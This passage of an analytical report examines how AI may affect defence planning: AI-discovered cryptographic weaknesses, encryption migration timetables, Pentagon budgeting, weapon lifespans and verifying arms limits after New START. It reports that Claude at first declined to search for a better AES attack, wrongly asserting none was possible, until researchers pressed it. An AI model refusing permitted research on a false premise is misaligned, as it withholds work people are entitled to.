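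Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but HAWK's designers confirmed this one, so it is hard to dispute. NIST candidates have failed before. In 2022 human researchers broke another, SIKE, with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI has reduced the expertise an attacker needs, since someone outside the field could now find a flaw that specialists had missed.

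The same report describes a second attack, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far from practical, and it does not affect the full cipher. The model needed about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. If this is typical, AI could produce possible attacks faster than defenders can check them.

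### RSA and the December warnings

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once. Claude made a known method faster but did not find a new one.

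RSA keys in use are usually at least 2,048 bits long, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder. That would take around a trillion GPU-years. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million AI GPUs in early 2026. Five million GPUs would need about 200,000 years to factor one key, so the September record does not threaten RSA as governments use it.

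A better mathematical method could make that estimate irrelevant, and AI companies may have found one for some of today's encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

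Neither the companies nor the government has said which encryption methods are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack that works on common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but cautions that cryptographers use the word for any attack that beats the intended security, even an impractical one. These clues mean that planners can no longer assume today's encryption is safe until a quantum computer arrives, although they do not show that anyone has read a military message or forged a military signature.

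### A timetable built for a threat that gives warning

The United States has planned the replacement of its encryption around quantum computers.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor publishes his algorithm |
| 2015 | NIST announces a competition for post-quantum methods |
| 2022 | The NSA sets requirements for classified and military networks |
| 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
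| 2027 | New equipment for those networks has to meet the requirements |
| 2030 | NIST plans to start phasing out RSA and elliptic curves in civilian government |
| 2035 | Target for completing the change |

The NSA set the 2035 target for military and classified networks in its original announcement, as Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported. The rule for new equipment takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). The 13 years between the 2022 announcement and the 2035 target are about 1,900 times as long as the HAWK attack took.

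That comparison is somewhat unfair, because finding one flaw is a much smaller job than replacing the encryption in every radio, satellite and ship. The difference in how much warning governments get matters more. Quantum computers are large machines whose development outsiders can follow, and governments will have had 41 years between Shor's paper and the 2035 target. A mathematical discovery, however, can come from a few days' work in a data centre, and a rival that made one would have strong reason to keep it secret.

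President Trump signed an order in June to speed up the replacement of encryption, and the NSA told operators of classified and military networks in December to accelerate immediately. NIST says it will soon publish a more aggressive timetable, according to Soghoian. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Armed forces will find it harder to match that pace, because much of their encryption is inside equipment they cannot update from a data centre.

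### Old messages and old machines

An adversary can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once it has a way to break the encryption. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose, in a passage that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes. For a message sent on the last day before the old encryption is replaced, the danger lasts for:

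years exposed = year of replacement + years the message must stay secret − year of the break

The table assumes that an adversary learns to break the old encryption in 2040.

| Message must stay secret for | Years exposed if replacement ends in 2035 | Years exposed if it ends in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 5 | 0 |
| 50 years | 45 | 37 |
| 75 years | 70 | 62 |

Faster replacement fully protects the ten-year secrets but only slightly shortens the exposure of the longest-lived ones. It cannot protect messages that an adversary has already stored. A 50-year secret sent in 2020 must stay protected until 2070, so a break in 2040 would expose it for 30 years whatever governments do now. Military links that use secret keys delivered in advance are safer because they can rely on ciphers such as AES without needing RSA or elliptic curves.

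An adversary gains little by storing old digital signatures, but a newly forged one works for as long as some machine still accepts the old method. The machines that are hardest to update are therefore most at risk. Many devices check the signature on their start-up software with a method fixed permanently in a chip to prevent intruders from changing it. To change the method, the owner has to replace the chip, which may mean waiting years for a ship's next overhaul and is practically impossible on a satellite. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

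### Secrets that encryption cannot protect

Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and it protects the design details of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Better encryption helps only against someone who intercepts the information, and AI might make interception unnecessary.

They distinguish between two kinds of secret. Social secrets concern people, such as what ministers said in a meeting about war plans. AI might infer much of this from public behaviour, budgets and past decisions, without a spy or leak. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told them that enemies could find American forces through patterns in their operations. Technological secrets concern the physical world or mathematics, so anyone clever enough can discover them independently. The British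 intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academic researchers published the same idea a few years later.

Technological secrets look more vulnerable to AI than secret decisions or plans, at least where a discovery is easy to check. A model can prove that it has found a way to break a code by breaking one, but it has no way to confirm a guess about what a cabinet decided. An inference about a war plan could still be dangerous if a government trusted it too much.

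Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew of the weaknesses discovered in December and kept them secret in order to read other countries' messages. There is no public evidence that it did. But if it did, AI has independently found a technological secret that a state had been protecting, and the NSA's rivals could use AI to find it too.

### Building systems whose algorithms can change

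Planners cannot know which method will fail next, but they can make methods easier to replace. In an "agile" system, the rest of the software can obtain a signature without depending on the method used to produce it. Each message carries a label that identifies its method, and an authorised update can add a new method or remove an old one. After the NSA's warning, Otto (2026) described the ability to switch methods as the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

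The post-quantum standards may also need replacing. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in two of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking them. It would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, much more computing than older attacks that are already impractical. But the group expects others to improve the attack. It recommends making each method quick to replace and continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's methods far more easily. It also suggests hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

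Agility is a hedge that costs money even if nobody uses it. Designers have to leave spare memory, processing power and room for longer signatures. Suppose this adds $500 to the price of each of 100,000 radios, or $50 million in total, and replacing the radios early would cost $20,000 each, or $2 billion. If an update cost almost nothing, the spare capacity would be worth buying whenever the chance of needing it was above 2.5 per cent. The threshold would be lower still for a satellite that nobody can reach.

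Agility also creates security risks. A system that supports several methods contains more code, and so more places for mistakes. An attacker may trick two devices into using the weakest method they share, so operators have to remove old methods as well as add new ones. The update mechanism relies on a signature, and an attacker who can forge it can use updates to get in. Allies have to change their equipment together or lose contact with one another. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down.

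Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before they commit to a method. At the price of the HAWK attack, NIST could have run a similar search on all nine candidates for about $900,000, a small sum beside the cost of replacing military equipment. A failed search would not prove a method safe. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, the model declined to look for a better attack on the grounds that none was possible, and it found one only after researchers told it to keep trying. NIST would have to repeat the searches with each new generation of models.

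Anthropic and several universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well AI models can attack them. Governments could use it as a signpost if they decided in advance what result would trigger a change of algorithm.

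## Defence budgets and the choice between long-lived and short-lived weapons

Replaceable encryption and spare electrical power on a submarine cost money years before anyone knows whether they will be useful. The US budget process takes about two years, and a major weapon then takes an average of twelve more to reach the armed forces. If AI makes forecasts go out of date sooner, the Pentagon can try to shorten these delays, or buy simpler weapons and replace them more often, though frequent replacement suits drones much better than nuclear forces.

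### From a discovery to a budget

Robert McNamara, then the US defense secretary, introduced the Pentagon's budget procedure in 1961 to tie spending to strategy. The procedure, now called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), typically begins more than two years before the Pentagon spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

In the planning phase, the Pentagon's policy office turns the national defence strategy into guidance on what the armed forces should buy and what they should give up. In programming, each service writes a spending plan for the next five years, which the Pentagon's cost-assessment office reviews. In budgeting, the comptroller's staff and the services turn the first year of that plan into a detailed request. The Pentagon sends the request to the White House budget office in December, and the president usually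 sends it to Congress in February. In execution, once Congress has approved the money, the services spend it and officials compare the results with the plan.

Suppose a Navy laboratory discovers in January 2027 that AI has made a sensor much better at finding submarines. The table shows how a new countermeasure would move through the procedure.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The laboratory reports its discovery, too late for the fiscal 2028 request |
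| Summer 2027 | The Navy includes a countermeasure in its five-year plan |
| December 2027 | The Pentagon sends its fiscal 2029 request to the White House |
| February 2028 | The president sends the request to Congress |
| October 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins |
| March 2029 | Congress passes the budget, five months late |
| 2041 | The countermeasure enters service, if it takes 12 years |

The Navy waits 21 months for the money if Congress is on time, and 26 months in this example. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double about seven times in 26 months.

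Late budgets are especially harmful to new programmes. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds existing programmes but generally forbids new ones. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to review the Pentagon's budget process, also found that the services typically write their spending plans before the official guidance is ready. As a result, a whole budget cycle can pass before those plans address a threat that planners have already recognised.

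The Pentagon can move faster in an emergency. In 2007 it made mine-resistant trucks for Iraq its top priority and delivered more than 10,000 within about two years. But manufacturers already knew how to build such trucks. Congress also supplied extra money because roadside bombs were killing soldiers every week, and a laboratory result about submarine detection would create much less urgency.

The 12-year figure in the table is the latest official average for major programmes. GAO measures the time from the start of a programme until the first units can use and maintain the weapon. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took about 11 years on average, and 17 unfinished ones are expected to take more than 12. GAO thinks the average will keep rising, because the current figure excludes six programmes so delayed that they have no new delivery date.

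### How Sentinel's costs limit later choices

Sentinel is the land-based missile that will replace the Minuteman III. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated its cost at $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81 per cent more than in September 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The original estimate was therefore about $78 billion. An increase that large triggers a review under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which is meant to control weapons costs. The Pentagon decided that the country needed Sentinel anyway, but it withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered a restructuring.

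Most of the increase came from construction work on the ground. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to dig 450 new silos, up to 120 of them on land it does not yet own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Breaking Defense reported that William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, admitted to reporters that officials had known too little about the ground works to estimate their cost well. AI had nothing to do with this error. The Air Force misjudged the condition of silos that its own engineers could inspect, so its forecasts of foreign technology deserve even less confidence.

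The final cost of the Sentinel missile is still unknown. In April 2026 the general in charge promised a new estimate by the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*), but it was not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The Air Force hopes to regain approval for full development by the end of 2026. It expects the first flight in 2027, while GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) gives March 2028, about four years later than first planned. The missile was due to enter service in 2029 and is now expected to enter service in the early 2030s.

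Cost growth in approved programmes reduces the money available for new ones. Suppose a service has $100 billion for new equipment and has already committed $70 billion of it. If the committed programmes become 20 per cent more expensive, they take $84 billion, and the money left for new ideas and for responding to surprises falls by almost half, from $30 billion to $16 billion. The real commitments are much larger. GAO counts 104 major programmes with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion, and that total rose by over $50 billion in a year even though there were four fewer programmes.

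In fiscal 2026 the Sentinel missile received $5.3 billion, the B-21 bomber $10.1 billion and the Columbia-class submarine $11 billion, including money for its suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026). Together these nuclear programmes received about 2.5 per cent of the $1.05 trillion for national defence. They put more pressure on the budgets of the individual services, because money rarely moves between services. Danzig, the former Navy secretary, explains in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that military leaders cannot take money from the Navy and give it to the Army, so only strong civilian leaders can force such a change.

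A government can take money from even a high-priority programme for a year. In fiscal 2025 the Trump administration moved $1.2 billion of Sentinel's $3.2 billion to other defence programmes. But the Air Force still has to replace the Minuteman, so it will need the money later.

China and Russia plan over longer periods. China's military plans follow the country's five-year economic plans, the latest of which covers 2026 to 2030, and the Communist Party has set further goals for 2035 and 2049. No legislature is likely to delay the party's budget, so it can fund a shipyard or a silo field steadily. But secrecy makes waste and theft easier to hide, and the faulty silo lids that American intelligence reported in 2024 may be one result. Russia's state armament programme covers ten years, and the government aims to write a new one about every five. The programme for 2011 to 2020 promised roughly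 20 trillion roubles. Its successor was meant to start in 2016 but slipped to 2018 after oil prices fell and the West imposed sanctions. Even with long plans, Russian weapons such as Sarmat have run late. Such plans also commit both governments to forecasts that AI could overturn.

### What the reforms have achieved

After a two-year review in which it interviewed more than 400 people, the commission proposed replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. Each service would submit one plan instead of a separate programme and budget, and senior leaders would issue their guidance by February, early enough to influence that plan. The commission also wanted to let the services carry 5 per cent of their operating money into a second year, so that they would have less reason to spend it on low priorities before it expired. It would also allow some new programmes to start under a continuing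 resolution.

In the Navy example, permission to start under a continuing resolution would save five months, or about 3 per cent of the 14 years between the laboratory's discovery and the finished countermeasure. The other changes might produce better decisions, but Congress would still vote on one budget a year. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to carry out the proposals. The Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* describes an effort to modernise the existing procedure, but gives no evidence so far that money reaches new programmes sooner.

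Faster development would save far more time. In November 2025 the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, under which it would manage related weapons together instead of one programme at a time and use more parts that the services can easily swap. The strategy also proposes exploring a new acquisition route for combinations of sensors and weapons, because no existing route can deliver them within 24 months of a request from commanders.

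The Pentagon has had discouraging results with an earlier shortcut, the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for projects that should take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology, and many of them struggled to deliver anything usable in time. The F-15EX fighter, which used mature technology, reached full production within five years. GAO recommends that fast programmes start only with technology that already works, field a simple first version and improve it in later rounds. This is good advice for drones and software, but it is much harder to follow with a missile silo, which the Air Force cannot improve every two years.

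Spending on autonomous weapons has grown faster than the Pentagon's ability to field them. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $1 billion. By the deadline it had fielded hundreds. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. For fiscal 2027 it requested roughly $54 billion for one new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received less than $250 million the year before. Most of that money depended on the same reconciliation bill as Golden Dome, so the Pentagon may never receive much of it.

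A smaller programme shows how frequent purchases can work. The Pentagon plans to spend about $1 billion on attack drones over four rounds and wants the price to fall from about $5,000 each in the first round to $2,300 in the last. Companies compete again in each round, so the Pentagon can take months instead of decades to drop a design that no longer works.

### When large numbers beat better weapons

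The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI could change the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and defence. It suggests that the US military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, commanders who act on their own initiative, and networks that keep working under attack.

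In RAND's example of quantity against quality, 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*. The result comes from a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War and is usually credited to the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, a force's strength is:

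strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 950 drones fight 100 superior aircraft, the aircraft win only if each is more than 90 times as effective as a drone. If each is 50 times as effective, the drones destroy all the aircraft and about 630 drones survive. Drones have usually been hard to use at this scale because each one needed a pilot, and AI could remove that limit.

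The square law exaggerates the advantage of numbers when only a few weapons can fight at once. In a series of duels, strength grows in proportion to numbers, so an aircraft would need to be only 9.5 times as effective as a drone. Cheap drones may also lack the range to reach the battle. In the Pacific they would need ships or bases to launch them, which an enemy could attack first. The model therefore fits a crowded front line better than a war across an ocean.

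The case for buying large numbers of expendable weapons applies poorly to nuclear forces, which do not have to win a battle of attrition. Once enough warheads can survive an attack, extra warheads may only persuade a rival to build more. Each warhead also needs scarce nuclear material, guards and protection against accidents, so nobody can treat it as expendable.

Commanders who act on their own initiative also suit nuclear forces poorly, because governments let very few people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's advice on deception and resilient networks applies much better. A state can add decoys, communication links and empty launch sites without adding warheads, and the attacker then has to spread its effort over more targets, as in RAND's example.

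### The price of a useful year

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that if AI makes design fast and cheap, factories and test ranges will limit progress. He wants the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheaper, short-lived weapons and to pay for them partly by spending less on maintenance. Steady orders would keep factories busy and let them switch quickly to new designs.

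Whether this saves money depends on how often weapons become obsolete. Suppose one platform costs 100 and lasts 40 years, while a simpler one costs 35 and lasts 10. If *h* is the yearly chance that a rival's discovery makes the platform useless, and *L* is its life in years, then:

expected useful life = (1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

At a yearly chance of 2 per cent, the long-lived platform has an expected useful life of 27.5 years and the short-lived one about 9.1. Dividing each platform's price by its expected useful life gives its cost per useful year.

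| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Chance within 40 years | Long-lived: cost per useful year | Short-lived: cost per useful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 55% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 86% | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 98% | 10.2 | 5.5 |

The long-lived and short-lived options cost the same if the chance of obsolescence is about 2.5 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over 40 years. A planner who thinks the long-lived platform has an even chance of remaining useful throughout that period should buy it. The case for short-lived weapons requires a fairly strong belief that AI, or something else, will make the platform obsolete within that time.

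The calculation treats obsolescence as sudden and complete, although a submarine that is easier to find may still be useful near friendly coasts. It also assumes that a replacement is ready when the old weapon fails. That assumption is the main objection to applying the calculation to nuclear forces, because a deterrent cannot have gaps, whereas an army can manage with outdated drones for a few years.

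A short life does not prevent such gaps. If a replacement takes *g* years to arrive after a weapon becomes obsolete, each useful year brings on average *h* × *g* years without a working weapon. The share of the time with a working weapon is therefore:

share of time covered = 1 / (1 + *hg*)

The formula does not include the weapon's planned life. At a yearly chance of 2 per cent and with the Pentagon's 12-year average, a force of one type would work 81 per cent of the time, whether its weapons were built to last 10 years or 40. If replacements took four years instead of 12, it would work 93 per cent of the time. A design team and a production line that can deliver a successor quickly therefore help. Short-lived weapons help only because frequent orders keep that team and production line working.

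A deterrent that works 93 per cent of the time is still far too unreliable to be a country's only one. Nuclear powers that can afford it therefore keep several types of weapon and introduce new ones before retiring the old. If two unrelated types each worked 81 per cent of the time, a country with both would be without a working deterrent less than 4 per cent of the time. However, two types cost roughly twice as much as one, and a single advance in AI might expose both.

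The Minuteman III shows another weakness of the idea of buying short-lived weapons. It was meant to serve for 10 years, according to GAO (2025), and has now served for more than 50, because it still worked and governments found a replacement too expensive. If a successor takes 12 years to develop, work on it has to begin two years before a 10-year weapon enters service, and few legislatures would pay to replace a weapon that the armed forces have not yet received.

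A mixture of long-lived and short-lived systems is more realistic. The United States could keep its warheads and submarine hulls for decades and replace sensors, software and decoys every few years. It could also save time by designing new missiles or aircraft to carry existing warheads, since even a modest change to a warhead takes a decade.

### Planning for forecasts to fail

Danzig made the general case for such flexibility in *Driving in the Dark*, a 2011 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that defence planners will always fail to foresee some important changes, however much they improve their forecasts, and should design programmes accordingly. He recommended making and carrying out decisions faster, postponing those that can wait, and building factories that can switch products. He also favoured adaptable equipment, more purchases for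 the short term, and competition between different approaches.

Old equipment can still be adaptable. The B-52 bomber was designed to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union from high altitude, but it later carried conventional bombs and cruise missiles because it had the space and lifting power for them. The Air Force is now giving it new engines and a new radar. Danzig's advice therefore supports long-lived platforms when they can be adapted.

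In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Danzig warned against waiting for artificial general intelligence to solve everything. In the 1990s he pushed for some troops to be vaccinated against anthrax, while some officers preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological weapon. He thinks AI calls for plans that change from month to month or year to year. That is sound advice for software, but it doesn't cover which decisions a submarine planner should reconsider first.

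Assumption-based planning addresses that question more directly. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and identify those that could fail within the plan's lifetime and would force them to change the plan if they did. For each, they choose signposts and hedges, and look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.

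Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in a 2003 RAND book, uses computers to test plans against many possible futures, without requiring planners to agree on how likely each future is. Planners look for the conditions in which a plan fails badly, then improve the plan and test it again. A common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. In the platform example, regret for the long-lived choice peaks at about 4.7 a year, when the chance of obsolescence is 10 per cent, while for the short-lived choice it never exceeds 1. A planner who fears the worst case would choose the short-lived platform, unless gaps matter more than cost.

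The answer depends on which futures the planners include. If nobody considers a chance above 3 per cent credible, the long-lived platform has the lower maximum regret. The method is most useful for showing that the disagreement is about whether the chance is above or below 2.5 per cent, which is easier to discuss than the future of AI in general.

Assumption-based planning suits a single large commitment such as the Columbia class. The table applies it to the last five boats, the only ones the Navy has not yet ordered.

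| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No rival will be able to track submarines continuously in the open ocean before 2060 |
| Signpost | New AI models find twice as many submarines in old sonar recordings as the first models tested, with no more false alarms |
| Shaping action | Keep the recordings secret, so that rivals cannot train models on them |
| Hedge | Design a revised version of the boat, with quieter equipment and more spare power |
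| Decision date | Summer 2029 |

The Navy plans to buy the eighth boat in fiscal 2031 and will write its spending plan for that year in the summer of 2029, so it has to decide by then whether to use the revised design. The design work would need funding in fiscal 2029, so the Navy would have to include it in the plan it writes in the summer of 2027. A signpost that appeared in 2032 would be too late to change most of the five boats.

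The hedge can be worth buying even if the assumption will probably hold. Suppose the design work costs $500 million and building the revised boats adds $5 billion, which the Navy would spend only if the signpost appeared. Five boats at $10 billion each, with a 40-year life, cost $1.25 billion per year of service. If the revision kept them useful for ten more years, it would save $12.5 billion, or $7.5 billion after the extra building cost. The design work would pay for itself if the chance that the revision was both needed and successful were above about 7 per cent.

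The signpost could give a false alarm or miss a real threat. Models might get better at detecting submarines in old recordings because they had learned the habits of particular American boats, which would not help them find Columbia-class submarines. A rival might also develop a detection method that does not use sound. The Navy would need separate signposts for other sensors, and it should choose them before the results arrive, when nobody yet has a programme to defend.

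### The cost of believing too much in AI

A government can also make the opposite mistake and abandon weapons that would have remained useful. In 1957 a British defence review concluded that missiles would soon replace most crewed fighters, and the government cancelled several aircraft projects. Missiles did improve enormously, but the review misjudged how soon they would make existing weapons useless, and Britain still flies crewed fighters almost 70 years later. A government that cancelled submarines because of AI could repeat that error.

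Recent American cancellations provide little evidence that AI is already making major weapons obsolete. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years, and the Navy cut a class of 20 frigates to two. GAO attributes both decisions to long delays and development problems. The Army did describe its decision as part of an effort to stop buying "obsolete systems", but a slow programme can become obsolete for reasons other than AI.

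Enthusiasm for new technology has also wasted a great deal of money. The US Army spent about $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, robots and sensors, before the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army had made three attempts in eight years to produce an augmented-reality headset for soldiers and still had no version ready for operations. Both projects depended on technology that was not ready when the large contracts began.

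The Pentagon has not so far overspent on AI as a whole. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI made up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He also warned that people often overestimate what AI can do, which may lead a country to overrate its own military strength. The $54 billion request makes overspending a more serious danger, since Replicator struggled to turn about $1 billion into usable weapons. Congress could release such money in stages, each conditional on tests in which the drones face jamming and an opponent who adapts.

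If Congress spends too much on drones, it can cut the budget the following year and lose only the money already spent. If it closes a submarine production line because of a forecast that proves wrong, the mistake is harder to correct, since the workers and suppliers disperse and a replacement could take more than a decade. Early signs of progress in AI are therefore a better reason to begin cheap research and design work than to cancel a weapon the country relies on to retaliate.

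## The end of New START and the difficulty of limiting AI-dependent forces

Flexible designs and early research help a government cope when a forecast fails, while an arms control treaty can make the forecast more reliable by limiting what a rival may build. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Although AI was not the main reason, it would make a successor harder to write, since the value of a nuclear force may increasingly depend on software that inspectors cannot count.

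### What New START told planners

The treaty set three limits for each country: 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The actual number of warheads could exceed 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, and a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

Every six months the two governments exchanged data on their forces, including the identification number of each missile and bomber. They also notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed one, and had sent more than 25,000 of these notifications by early 2023. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered.

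A few random checks make large-scale cheating risky. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty would have an 88 per cent chance.

The cap on each side's warheads also helped the other side estimate how many of its own missiles would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 400 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying one. If the attacker can spare 400 warheads for the silos, about 80 missiles survive. If it can spare 800, or two for each silo, only about 16 survive, fewer than the 20 that earlier examples treated as enough to deter. Without a cap, planners have to guess which case applies. The United States and Russia could both add warheads fairly quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer than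 they can hold.

New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Even with the full extension, it lasted only about a third as long as a Columbia-class submarine is expected to serve.

### How the treaty lapsed

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty in February 2021. Two years later Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding most of its own data. By the time the treaty expired, planners had gone almost six years without inspections and about three without full data exchanges.

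The treaty did not allow a second extension, so only a new agreement or an informal promise could have kept the limits in place. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries promise to observe the main limits for another year. Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a new agreement. When the six months ended in August, there was still no dialogue, and Moscow saw little point in further offers, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

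Perry World House blames the failure to extend New START mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American fears that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The dates also suggest that AI played little part. Inspections stopped more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and Russia suspended its participation less than three months after the release.

### Where the three governments stand

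US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) compares China's estimated 620 warheads with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, totals that include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

Equal limits would be hard to agree on at any level, because a limit at China's present number would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 80 per cent of their usable warheads, while one at the present American number would let China's arsenal grow about sixfold. Unequal limits would require China to agree in writing to permanent inferiority.

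Russia wants to discuss more than nuclear weapons. In November, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He added that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear arms alone when new kinds of weapon are appearing. Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* reported that Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had already declared Trump's planned missile interceptors a threat to strategic stability.

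Ryabkov was speaking the day after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no force limits and does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it also has no timetable, and that Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The Arms Control Association is unimpressed by the promise, because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Any new treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Planners should therefore expect to work without agreed limits for at least several years.

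### Why software resists counting

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside them, but have no method that all experts would accept as proof.

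Like an AI model, a missile's warheads cannot be seen from outside, so New START had the host country open the missile for inspectors. This worked because crews need time and heavy equipment to change a missile's load. But an armed force could replace an AI model minutes after the inspectors left, and could make a thousand copies at almost no cost, so counting the copies would be of little use.

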